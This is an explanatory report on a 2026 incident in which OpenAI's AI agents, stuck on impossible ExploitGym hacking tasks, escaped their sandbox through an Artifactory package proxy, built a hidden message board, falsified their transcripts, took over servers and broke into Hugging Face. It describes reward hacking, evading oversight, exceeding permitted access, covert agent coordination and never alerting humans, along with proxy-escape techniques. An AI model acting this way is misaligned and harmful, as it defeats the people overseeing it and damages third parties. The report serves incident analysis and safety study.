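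GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on OpenAI's internal set of hacking puzzles, which was too easy to show the limits of its ability. OpenAI therefore relied on a harder test, in which the model spent days looking for flaws in widely used software. It found promising flaws but never turned them into a complete working attack. OpenAI attributed this mainly to the model's poor judgement about which leads to pursue.

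The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model before its release, and OpenAI included the results in the system card. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95% of AISI's expert-level tasks, compared with 85% for GPT-5.5, its predecessor, although the margins of error overlap. AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must break through from an initial foothold. GPT-5.6 Sol completed a 32-step range called The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts, where GPT-5.5 had managed 2. It never finished a second range, Doing Life, though it reached step 21 of 23 in three attempts. A human expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

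AISI qualified these results because its ranges have no defenders trying to stop the attack and no penalty for setting off alarms. It concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access and had been told to attack. At Hugging Face, the agents had to find their own way in, and nobody had told them to go there.

The attack is mostly evidence about a model other than GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI may well have been right on July 21 that the incident showed such abilities being used in the real world. Sol repeated a known exploit and read some data, which was well within what the tests had led people to expect.

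The tests were less informative about what many agents could do together. Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol had trouble coordinating long operations and staying coherent during them. On the message board, agents could divide the work and pass on their findings when one of them stopped. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably have missed, even if it ran for a very long time. Testing one agent alone can therefore underestimate the danger when thousands run at once and find a way to communicate.

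One of Irregular's tests had given direct evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol could break out of a closed environment. The model was instructed to run code outside a sandbox. It found a fix that the sandbox software's developers had made 55 minutes before the test began, worked out which flaw the fix corrected, and used that flaw to escape. It finished about five hours after the developers made the fix, which reached users four days later. Unlike the agents in July, which escaped to cheat on their assignment, the model had been told to escape in this test.

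There were also signs that the model might exceed its instructions. OpenAI reported in the system card that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user had not asked for, though at low rates. The Decoder reported that AISI caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating in 12.6% of test runs, but that all five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models AISI tested cheated to some extent.

GPT-5.6 Sol is no longer OpenAI's strongest model at hacking. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares it with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had been preparing during the summer. Astra solved 63% of the easiest group of challenges involving real software and devices, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%. On long attack scenarios, Astra averaged 59% and GPT-5.6 Sol 27%. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. AISI reported in September that, in simulations, Astra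 carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

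## The test and why the agents tried to cheat it

Many software flaws are first noticed when a program crashes. Turning a crash into an attack that takes control of the program is much harder. ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI was running in July 2026, measures whether an AI agent can turn a flaw into such an attack. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) introduced the benchmark in May. Researchers at UC Berkeley, the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, UC Santa Barbara and Arizona State University designed it. Co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave feedback, arranged access to their companies' models and helped run some experiments. One of the two OpenAI co-authors was Eric Wallace, who later presented the company's account at Black Hat.

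### What an agent has to do

The 898 tasks come from real flaws that developers had already fixed. Of these, 520 concern ordinary programs, such as video and encryption software, and 185 concern V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers. The other 193 concern the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

For each task, the agent receives the source code of the vulnerable program, a working copy, a short description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. By default it does not get the developers' fix, which would show where the flaw is. The agent then attacks a copy of the program running in a separate environment, called the target. It can try any number of times within the time limit and can reset the target if something breaks.

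The target holds a flag, a piece of secret data the agent has no permission to read. To read it, the agent must get the target to run code with rights the agent should not have. A correct flag is therefore good evidence of a break-in, but it does not show how the agent got in.

Software often contains several flaws, and Wang and colleagues wanted every model to work on the same one, so they counted a task as solved only if the attempt also passed a check by another AI agent. This judge read the record of the attempt and decided whether the model had used the assigned flaw rather than an easier one or a published attack. When human experts reviewed 58 attempts, one AI judge agreed with them on all 58 and another on 56. The agents in July read about this check, and it shaped much of what they did.

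The benchmark's designers also expected agents to look for answers online. In their own experiments, they blocked almost all internet access, except for installing packages and fetching the tools needed to build V8. OpenAI's sandbox was set up in much the same way, with a single opening for packages.

### One task from start to finish

Wang and colleagues describe how GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, solved one of the V8 tasks. The model started with a five-line program that was supposed to trigger the flaw. The program crashed only a version of V8 that developers use for testing, and produced a harmless error message in the normal version.

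The agent confirmed this, then worked out the real cause of the problem. It rewrote the input so that the normal version of V8 would read memory it should not have touched. This leak was small and useless by itself, but over several more steps the agent widened it until it could read memory anywhere in the program. It used what it read to work out how to take control, and finally made V8 run the helper program that reveals the flag. The agent had built the attack on a practice copy, so it then sent the finished version to the target and collected the flag. An AI judge confirmed that it had used the assigned flaw.

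The researchers had switched off several standard protections for this run. When they switched them back on, GPT-5.4 could no longer complete the attack.

Each step in this example depended on the one before. Without the first small leak that the original flaw allowed, the agent would have had nothing to widen, however long it worked.

### The results in May

Each agent had one attempt of up to two hours at each task, with the protections off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54. No other model solved more than 15. When the researchers repeated the successful tasks with the protections on, Mythos Preview still solved 45, GPT-5.5 solved 21 and GPT-5.4 solved 3.

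Those figures are now out of date. According to OpenAI, its internal tests had by August produced at least one correct answer for 700 of the 898 tasks, compared with 239 solved in all the May experiments combined. The comparison is rough because OpenAI made many attempts at each task and let some agents work for far longer.

The May experiments also gave an early sign of the trouble in July. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, 90 of them through a flaw other than the one it was assigned. Usually an agent came across a more useful flaw nearby and switched to it. In rarer cases, which Wang and colleagues found more striking, an agent concluded that the assigned flaw was unusable and looked for an entirely new way in. Those agents stayed inside the test, but the agents in July did the same thing well outside it.

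Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up early after deciding that a flaw could not be exploited. ExploitGym counts that as a failure even when the model is right.

The researchers also tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's ordinary safety filters on. The filters stopped the agent before its first action in 88.2% of cases, and the agent made no progress towards an attack in the rest. This supports OpenAI's later claim that its production classifiers would have flagged such work.

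### Tasks that may have had no solution

Wang and colleagues did not have a known working attack for every task, and they warned that some of the flaws might be impossible to exploit. OpenAI later found that, over many attempts, no model had produced a correct answer for 198 tasks, or 22% of the benchmark. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board they had improvised through Artifactory. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

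The 22% figure counts unsolved tasks, some of which may still be possible. Wijk and colleagues give a higher figure of roughly 30–40% for tasks that are truly impossible, which they attribute to the benchmark's authors. The two figures can both be right. The higher one counts a task as impossible if the assigned flaw cannot yield the flag, but an agent might still reach the flag through another flaw, and OpenAI could then have recorded a correct answer.

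The agent that started the main message board had one of these tasks. It had concluded that its assigned flaw could never reveal the flag, because the program threw away the output of the faulty code. In its first message, it asked other agents for ideas.

An agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, but one with an impossible task fails if it gives up. It gets no credit for correctly reporting that the task cannot be done, so it has reason to try anything that might earn a pass. Wijk and colleagues add that because the tasks involved existing software, agents often thought of downloading other versions of it or looking up instructions for attacking it, and both ideas led them to the package server.

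### Long budgets and persistence

OpenAI limited how much reasoning each agent could do, but it set some of the limits far above those in its products, and many agents ran for several days. The high limits were sensible because a short test can understate what a model can do. In May, when Wang and colleagues extended the time limit to six hours, Mythos Preview kept solving new tasks well after the two-hour mark, with no clear levelling off.

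But a large budget also gives an agent with an impossible task more time to look for a way round it. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to probe their sandbox and end up on the message board, partly because an agent that runs for longer has more chances to come across the board. OpenAI also found that its models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task, and that they turned to more out-of-bounds methods as time went on.

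That persistence was partly deliberate, because OpenAI had trained the research model for it. Persistence is valuable when a hard task has a solution, but when there is none, a model that stops early does no damage and gets the same score as one that works for days.

OpenAI attributed the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. The combination may have been rare, but OpenAI should have expected at least two of its parts. It had trained the models to be persistent on purpose, and two of its researchers had co-written the May paper that warned about impossible tasks.

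### How outsiders studied the agents' motives

Most of the public evidence about why the agents acted as they did comes from the METR–Redwood investigation. The three investigators originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July. OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts that it had selected, then about 200 more. The investigators tried to trace a sample of messages about the attack to the agents that wrote them, but most of those agents were missing from the set. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the activity.

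OpenAI invited Wijk and colleagues back twice, for six days in total, and on the last visit gave them the much fuller set of 1,196 transcripts. They estimate that their final collection covers a little over 90% of the board's activity from July 7 to 13. They also received the contents of the board and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. The later visits made their conclusions about the group as a whole much stronger.

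OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI asked the investigators to add one of the seven, which was whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour. The answer, that impossible tasks helped to drive the cheating, is convincing, but some of the excluded questions might have produced findings less comfortable for OpenAI.

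OpenAI could redact the report and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, so many of the examples are paraphrases. The investigators wrote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stood by their conclusions.

The investigators' reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, is a more serious weakness. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. The investigators spot-checked this work but often had to trust it. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless-sounding description, and the model's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators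 could not rule out that the model had lied to them, although they found no case of it. If the model's mistakes tended to favour the agents, the report's findings of bad behaviour are more reliable than its findings that some kinds were rare.

The investigators also could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. With access, they could have changed one condition at a time, for example by telling the agents exactly how the scorer worked, and checked whether the agents still attacked. Instead they had to rely on the reasons the agents wrote down. The agents were very open about cheating in their chains of thought, which makes those reasons somewhat more credible, but a model's stated reason is not always what caused its behaviour.

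### Stealing answers or studying the scorer

On July 21, OpenAI wrote that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. OpenAI gave the same explanation in its August report, writing that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and describing the attack as an attempt to find or steal answers. The METR–Redwood report gives a different main motive.

By the time the attack on Hugging Face began, the agents no longer needed to steal flags. Wijk and colleagues found that within four hours of the first message on the main board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags and confirmed that their method worked. By the early hours of July 9, more than two days before the attack, they could produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything.

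The agents concluded that a correct flag would not be enough, because the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI had told them that they must use the assigned flaw and would fail if they used another approach. They had also read the ExploitGym paper, which describes an AI judge that reads the record of each attempt. Those that had already seen their flag by the illegitimate route called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the judge to notice and disqualify them.

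This inference was reasonable but wrong. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had not included the judge in its version of the test. An agent could have received a perfect score just by submitting the flag it had worked out.

Agents spent days looking for a way to make a false success look real. Some built versions of their target programs that were easier to attack and tried to get the test to use them. Others looked for ways to influence the scoring. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work, and the investigators found small test falsifications in at least 96 transcripts. OpenAI wrote that no attempt it had observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see.

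Agents hoped that records of earlier test runs on Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked. On July 9, the agent that had started the board noticed a restricted dataset there containing another model's attempts at CyberGym, a similar benchmark that shares many of ExploitGym's tasks. The agent asked whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. This gives some support to OpenAI's statement that the models had "inferred" that the site might hold useful material.

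To find out how common this motive was, Wijk and colleagues used AI to analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of July 11, during the hour when the most agents joined. Most agents gave several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
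| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Getting a target program reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysis also tried to identify each agent's main motive. It labeled about 60 of the 100 agents as trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 as trying to find solutions or records of other attempts. The investigators did not check these labels in detail, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to separate. An agent that wanted the record of an earlier attempt might have hoped to copy a solution, to see how the scorer had treated it, or both.

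OpenAI's first account was therefore incomplete, but it had some basis, since most of these agents were also interested in solutions. The labels are uncertain, but other evidence also suggests that the scorer was the main motive. The agents already had a way to produce the flags, and many were convinced that their tasks were impossible, which would mean there was no legitimate solution to steal.

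Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help. The agent that first ran code on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that even failed attempts by earlier agents "could have novel exploration". Some thought Hugging Face might host part of the scorer or the machines running their targets. One of the main organisers of the cheating asked others to look for such a connection, and they found none.

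OpenAI told agents that they would fail if they took another route to the flag, but it left out the judge, so it had no automatic check to enforce this. If OpenAI counted every correct flag as a pass, its scores could be badly inflated. GPT-5.5's total in May would have risen from 120 to 210 if counted that way. The agents tried hard to evade a check that did not exist. If they had known it was missing, they would have had much less reason to attack Hugging Face, though many would presumably still have cheated.

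### Working for the group

On July 21, OpenAI called the models "hyperfocused", which fits the effort they put into passing the test but leaves out how much they did for one another. OpenAI had given each agent its own task and had meant to keep them apart, but agents regularly shared discoveries that did nothing for their own scores, and some handed over their notes as their runs were ending. Wijk and colleagues looked for agents that took from the group without contributing and did not notice any.

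Some agents went further and risked their own tasks. The agents were trying to find out what the scorer did after a submission, but each agent's run ended when it submitted. Recruiters therefore asked agents with little budget left to end their runs in a way that would send information back to the rest. Other volunteers tried to crash their own targets, despite the risk of losing them permanently.

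When one agent that had promised to take part in such an experiment tried to put it off by two hours, a recruiting agent pressed it to keep its word because the result could save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent had earlier reasoned, "We should obey collective." It appears to have gone ahead with the experiment, though the investigators could not confirm this.

Agents that called themselves poisoned already expected to fail, so they had less to lose by volunteering, and some gave this as a reason. The sacrifices were therefore often smaller than they sound, but a model that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to make them. One OpenAI researcher suggested to the investigators that the models had learned to make such sacrifices from training in which they worked together. Agents may also have treated requests on the board as instructions.

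### What the agents knew about the limits

Wijk and colleagues saw no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. They had AI check between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs that agents understood they were doing something unintended, and the AI found strong evidence that the agents often did. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, "not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it."

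Ethical doubts occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part. Another had a key that could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines and decided not to use it for that, but kept using its stolen credentials. A third considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access and proposed this on the board. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the third agent accepted the veto. These agents could evidently recognise limits and keep to them, which makes the rest of their behaviour harder to explain by ignorance.

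None of the agents told a human what was going on. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six that considered it, but none that tried. Some decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it but did not look for one. At least one agent raised the alarm on the message board, so the warning went to the agents carrying out the attack.

The agents seem to have focused much more on automated checks than on people. The investigators found that the agents often reasoned about getting past security systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, but showed only rare and weak signs of intending to deceive humans. This reassuring finding depends more than most on GPT-5.6 Sol having read the transcripts fairly.

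Critics later argued over whether "rogue" was the right word for such agents. They broke rules they understood, but they were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set them.

### What training had rewarded

The outside investigators did not examine how the models had come to behave this way, so the only detailed explanation is OpenAI's own. It centres on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. If an unintended shortcut earns a high score, the model learns to take shortcuts. Researchers have known about this problem, called reward hacking, for many years.

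After the incident, OpenAI searched past training runs and found cases it had missed. In one, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It was allowed only to send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the results. The agent found a weakness that gave it access to the hidden copy, copied it exactly and received a reward.

Another case was closer to what happened in July. An agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, discovered that its browser had far more control over the machine than intended, and used that control to change the time. OpenAI wrote that the model received a reward in cases like this, which can teach it that exploring and breaking into its surroundings is a good response to a task that seems impossible. OpenAI tries to repair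 broken training tasks but says that the scale of its training makes it hard to guarantee that every task can be solved as intended.

OpenAI says cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the incident. Most of it was fairly mundane, such as finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. The agents also probed the surrounding systems more over the part of one training run shown in a chart OpenAI published. The company adds that it can be hard to decide what counts as cheating, since users sometimes want an agent to find an unexpected shortcut.

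OpenAI gives a similar explanation for the cooperation. It trains models to work together through an official tool, and in rare cases agents without it learned to exchange information through improvised channels. In the training run OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

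The explanation is plausible, and OpenAI had little to gain by admitting that it had rewarded this behaviour. But outsiders have not been able to check it, and a trend in training does not show how much training contributed to the later attack. The test conditions probably mattered a lot too, since OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could cut such attacks more than 100-fold.

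OpenAI also acknowledges that it trained the research model during a period when agents were already leaving one another messages in Artifactory and using it to reach the internet. OpenAI thinks the improvised communication it had rewarded in training probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents. When OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7, the agents had a new message board running within a day.

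## How the agents got out of the test environment

On July 21, OpenAI said the models had escaped a "highly isolated environment" by exploiting a zero-day in the package proxy. The models did get out through the proxy, Artifactory, but agents had been misusing it since at least April and had taken it over in June. They didn't need a zero-day to start leaving one another messages there.

### The sandbox and its opening

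OpenAI ran each agent's commands in a container, a walled-off part of a machine. Programs in a container normally can't see or change anything outside it. According to OpenAI's technical report, a container could offer most of what an ordinary computer does, including a command line, a browser and a way to install software. Separate controls outside the container determined what it could contact over the network. This separation is sensible because an agent that breaks out of its container has not yet changed the network rules.

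Internet access depended on the task. Some runs had none, while others could read web pages through WebCache, a service that fetched pages under centrally set restrictions. Many could also install packages through Artifactory, which OpenAI ran on its own servers.

Companies use Artifactory so that their machines don't have to contact public software sites directly. When a program requests a package, Artifactory downloads it from the public site, passes it on and keeps a cached copy for later requests. This speeds up downloads and lets the company control in one place which packages come in. But every sandbox must be able to reach the Artifactory server, and that server must be able to reach the internet.

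The first requirement created a possible way out. If an agent could trick Artifactory into requesting an address the agent chose, Artifactory would fetch the page and return it to the agent. The sandbox's network controls don't stop this kind of weakness, called server-side request forgery, because the agent contacts only Artifactory, which they allow.

Agents could also communicate through the shared server, because each could find what others had left there. The cache revealed agents' activity as well. Wijk and colleagues paraphrase one agent's realisation that it could see which packages other users had fetched. In July, some agents requested discussion pages with made-up names from a software-hosting site, because Artifactory stored the names where others could read them. An agent can therefore leave a message on such a server without permission to upload anything.

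In the spring, agents didn't need such tricks because the shared login OpenAI had given them for fetching packages also let them store files. Artifactory has a permission called "Deploy/Cache", which may explain why a login intended for downloads also allowed uploads.

### From a stray file to administrator access

The first file that OpenAI knows an agent wrote to Artifactory dates from April 20. On May 8, during training, another agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible, but the agent couldn't reach Google Drive. It tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch the documents, and left a file on the server in the process.

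Four days later, an agent in a different training run needed a protein database file that was also out of reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" It doubted this would work, adding "but likely no" when it considered the idea in the chain of thought that OpenAI published. By the next day, other agents had begun finding such notes, and they went on to write their own. This was the first message board, and agents needed only the shared login to use it.

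On May 26, agents used Artifactory to reach the internet, partly with information from the board. OpenAI's timeline is unclear about how much access this gave them. The May 26 entry describes Artifactory as a relay to "arbitrary external hosts", but another entry dates the first request to an arbitrary destination to June 4. Also on May 26, agents in an unrelated run got past WebCache by using exposed Hugging Face accounts to build a relay outside OpenAI.

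The agents' reach grew over the next month. On June 12, an agent got Artifactory to send a request to its own internal interface, so the same kind of weakness now gave access to services both inside and outside OpenAI. On June 17, agents held their first confirmed two-way exchange on a second Artifactory server. Early on June 26, they began posting the exact form of the requests that got them out.

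That evening the agents took control of the server. Artifactory issues tokens that record what a user may do, and signs them to prevent tampering. But it didn't check the signature properly when renewing a token, so an agent with an ordinary login could get a genuine administrator token. Within about twenty minutes, agents had created two administrator accounts. They then installed plugins, which are scripts that add functions to Artifactory, and by June 29 were using them to run commands on the server.

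The agents exposed their activity by overloading the server, which stopped working late on July 4. Responders found the unauthorised account and plugins the next day, took the server offline and built a new one, which came online early on July 6. They removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the faulty token functions and restricted the kinds of request that agents could make. The new server started empty, so the message board was also erased, which OpenAI calls a side effect.

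These measures blocked the methods that agents had already used. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed on July 6. But OpenAI had kept the same software, which was still connected to the internet and reachable from many sandboxes. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

### The escape of July 8 and 9

The earliest run in the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received began at about 21:00 UTC on July 7. At 00:06 on July 8, an agent reached the public bug tracker of Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser. OpenAI attributes the renewed internet access to a different flaw in Artifactory, which also let agents send outside requests through the server.

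Tens of thousands of agents can use a lot of computing power in three hours, which is consistent with the compute-intensive search that OpenAI described on July 21.

#### The new message board

The agents also started communicating again that day, this time by writing messages in the names of directories, the folders in which Artifactory keeps its files. OpenAI dates the first such entry to 16:01 UTC, while Wijk and colleagues date the main board's first message to about 23:00. The two times probably refer to different actions by the same agent. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agent that founded the board discovered that it could create directories, made several test entries, and asked for help seven hours after the discovery.

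At first, the founder was looking on the server for program code or other information that might help with its task. It posted its request for ideas only after noticing that other agents were using the same server. It didn't know that some agents had already started a smaller board by another method. When replies arrived, it apparently thought many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment, without realising that its own post had inspired them.

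Three hours after that first post, 53 agents had sent 1,188 messages. They started messages with the same two letters so that others could find them, and gave themselves names that others could reply to. By the next morning they were sharing files by cutting them into pieces small enough to fit into directory names. A single file could need thousands of entries, so most of the board's roughly 1.2 million entries were fragments of files. Later, after some agents had impersonated others, they developed a way to sign their messages cryptographically.

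OpenAI had removed the shared login two days earlier, which closed the route that agents had used in May. But the server still allowed anonymous writing, so the agents created the directories for the new board without logging in.

#### Control of the host machine

OpenAI ran the containers inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers. On July 9, an agent running the internal research model gained full control of the virtual machine around its container. Later that night, a second agent independently did the same. OpenAI doesn't say what weakness either agent used.

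The second agent then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. These controls were separate from the container, so they still worked as intended after the agent had broken out of it. The agent got around the block by sending its requests through Artifactory.

According to Wijk and colleagues, breaking out of a container also let agents replace part of the system that ran their commands, which is how they eventually falsified commands in their transcripts.

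#### From relay to open internet

Artifactory is built to fetch packages, not browse the web, so sending everything through it was awkward. On the morning of July 9, agents began combining it with public web tools that could relay more complicated requests. They also broke into an application a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. The application ran CyberGym, the benchmark related to ExploitGym, and required no login. Its container had ordinary internet access, so agents could use it to work from outside the test environment. Modal told OpenAI that its own platform had not been compromised.

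Meanwhile, agents were still working on the test itself. Starting that day, an agent in one run exploited another previously unknown flaw to make Artifactory store its files under the name of a trusted CyberGym container image. The plan was for the agent's assigned target to restart from the altered image and run the agent's code. The substitution in Artifactory worked, but OpenAI found no evidence that any machine used the image.

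### Where the July 21 account went wrong

OpenAI said in its July 21 statement that the models moved from the proxy to another machine, which had internet access. OpenAI's technical report doesn't mention such a machine in its account of the escape. Agents were reaching the internet through Artifactory from the first minutes of July 8, a day before the first virtual machine takeover that OpenAI describes. The agent that tried to connect from a virtual machine it controlled was blocked until it went back to Artifactory.

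Agents moved between OpenAI's machines on July 19, after the attack on Hugging Face was over. An earlier attack had helped make this possible. On July 13, agents exploited a flaw in how Artifactory processes Ruby software packages, ran their own code on the server and stole the key it uses to sign tokens, which let them create administrator tokens at will. Some of this material remained in a part of the cache that anyone could read without logging in, where the relative of Astra found it on July 19.

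Also on July 19, agents took control of the machine running Artifactory and then gained administrator rights over a cluster. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also created public entry points that may have exposed a few internal systems to internet traffic. OpenAI says none of this affected customer data.

OpenAI now writes that these attacks on its infrastructure "did not contribute to" the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI may have confused the two episodes in its July 21 statement, since responders had been dealing with the second for only two days. The original sentence is still on the page, and none of the dated additions corrects it.

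The agents only had to trick Artifactory to get out, but the July 21 statement implies that they had to get past the proxy and then through a series of machines. This error makes the test environment sound more secure than it was.

### JFrog's fixes

JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, published its account on July 27 and added to it on August 5. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) confirms that OpenAI's models found several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory that could give unintended internet access. JFrog said it had already protected customers of its cloud service. Customers who run the software themselves, as OpenAI did, had to install an update.

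JFrog published 13 flaws that day, according to its list of security advisories. It rated eight high in severity and five medium. Four could make Artifactory send requests it should not send. JFrog published another 30 flaws by August 28, for a total of 43 in about a month. The list has only 20 from December 2021 to January 2026. Many of the new flaws may be unrelated to the incident, but they suggest that Artifactory had many undiscovered weaknesses for agents to find.

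JFrog doesn't say which flaws the agents used. *Before the Hugging Face Breach*, from it-daily, notes that at least three of the July 27 entries credit OpenAI researchers with reporting the flaws. OpenAI later identified the image substitution flaw, which JFrog had published on August 12. Two of the July 27 entries closely match OpenAI's descriptions of the token flaw from June 26 and the package flaw from July 13. Nobody has publicly matched an entry to the flaw that gave agents internet access on July 8.

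JFrog presents its response as a model of speed and warns that a vendor who takes weeks to act on such a flaw gives "a gift to attackers". OpenAI reported the token flaw on July 6, and JFrog published it three weeks later. But the version number JFrog gives for the repair is older than the July 27 update, so customers may have been able to install it sooner, and it may be unfair to apply the warning to JFrog itself.

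JFrog also wrote that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event", but didn't say which event it meant. If it meant the outage that OpenAI investigated on July 5, "fully patched" can only refer to the flaws known at the time, because agents exploited another one on July 8. The claim makes more sense if JFrog was counting from the alert on July 19.

JFrog's release notes, *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*, warn that several of the flaws could together allow a critical attack if a customer has enabled anonymous access, which lets people use the server without logging in. The setting is off by default, and JFrog advises against it for production systems. OpenAI has not said whether it had turned the setting on. The agents could create directories and read parts of the cache without a login, which suggests that it had. But this isn't certain, because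 JFrog also disclosed a flaw that could give an anonymous visitor a token even with the setting off.

JFrog kept tightening the software's security. On September 5 it turned off remote installation of plugins by default, which would have blocked an easy way to run commands on the server, similar to the one agents had used in June. It also now requires customers to log in to download new versions. In late August, JFrog disclosed a critical flaw that could let an outsider become an administrator, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) cites reports that attackers were already exploiting it. Neither organisation connects that flaw to OpenAI's agents.

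### Were "isolated" and "zero-day" fair descriptions?

"Zero-day" is accurate for several of the weaknesses, but not for all of them.

| Date | What agents gained | Weakness | Zero-day? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12 | First message board | Shared login that could write files | No |
| May 26 | Internet access | Artifactory sent requests for agents | OpenAI doesn't say |
| June 26 | Administrator rights in Artifactory | Faulty check when renewing tokens | Yes |
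| July 8 | Internet access again | Artifactory sent requests for agents, through a different flaw | Yes |
| July 8 | New message board | Server accepted new directories without a login | None described |
| July 9 | Control of virtual machines | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| July 13 | Ability to run code on Artifactory | Unsafe processing of packages | Yes |
| July 19 | Control of the machine under Artifactory | Recently published Linux flaw | No |

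The word also suggests bad luck. That is a reasonable defence for the first break-in but a weak one for July 8, because agents had already used the same server to reach the internet in May and taken it over in June. OpenAI had good reason to expect that they would find another flaw, even if it could not have known which one.

It could also have limited what an agent could do with an unknown flaw. A separate firewall that let Artifactory contact only approved package sites would probably have blocked the request to Chromium's bug tracker, whatever weakness the agent had used. The firewall would not have stopped everything, because Artifactory also fetched material from GitHub, where people publish far more than packages, and a firewall at the edge of the network would not have blocked messages between sandboxes.

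The description "highly isolated" is harder to defend. The agents had no direct internet connection, and the network controls blocked one agent's attempt to make one. But their separation from the internet depended on a single complicated program handling every request correctly. The agents were hardly isolated from one another, because they shared a server they could write to.

OpenAI's phrase describes the environment the company had meant to build. Before it restarted the tests on July 7, some of its staff had seen agents use Artifactory to communicate and to reach the internet.

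## What the agents did inside Hugging Face

The agents reached the internet early on July 8, and a little over three days later they were reading files on Hugging Face's production servers. They spent much of that time setting up a base outside OpenAI and looking for accounts to use. They ran their first command on a dataset worker on the afternoon of July 11, and less than 13 hours later they had administrative access across several of Hugging Face's clusters.

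### The size of the attack

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions and sorted them into roughly 6,280 groups. The first action took place at 02:28 UTC on July 9 and the last at 14:14 UTC on July 13, according to the summary of Hugging Face's technical timeline that Schneier quotes. The agents were inside Hugging Face's own systems for only about two and a half of those roughly four and a half days. Hugging Face later corrected its wording to make this distinction, according to the blogger Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

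The daily totals come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Date | Recovered actions | Main development |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Agents take over a machine outside OpenAI |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Agents find exposed Hugging Face credentials |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Agents read files on dataset workers, then run code and gain wider access |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Agents collect private data and more credentials |
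| July 13 | 1,130 | Agents download source code, and Hugging Face locks them out |

About 44% of the recovered actions fall on July 11, a Saturday.

Most of the agents' actions "went nowhere", Hugging Face wrote in a passage reproduced in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The agents tried many routes, switched channels when something blocked them, and went back to earlier leads. Hugging Face thought a capable human attacker could have found and exploited the same weaknesses: unsafe dataset processing, exposed cloud credentials, overly broad access rights, and credentials that stayed valid for too long. The unusual part was how many routes the agents could try in a weekend.

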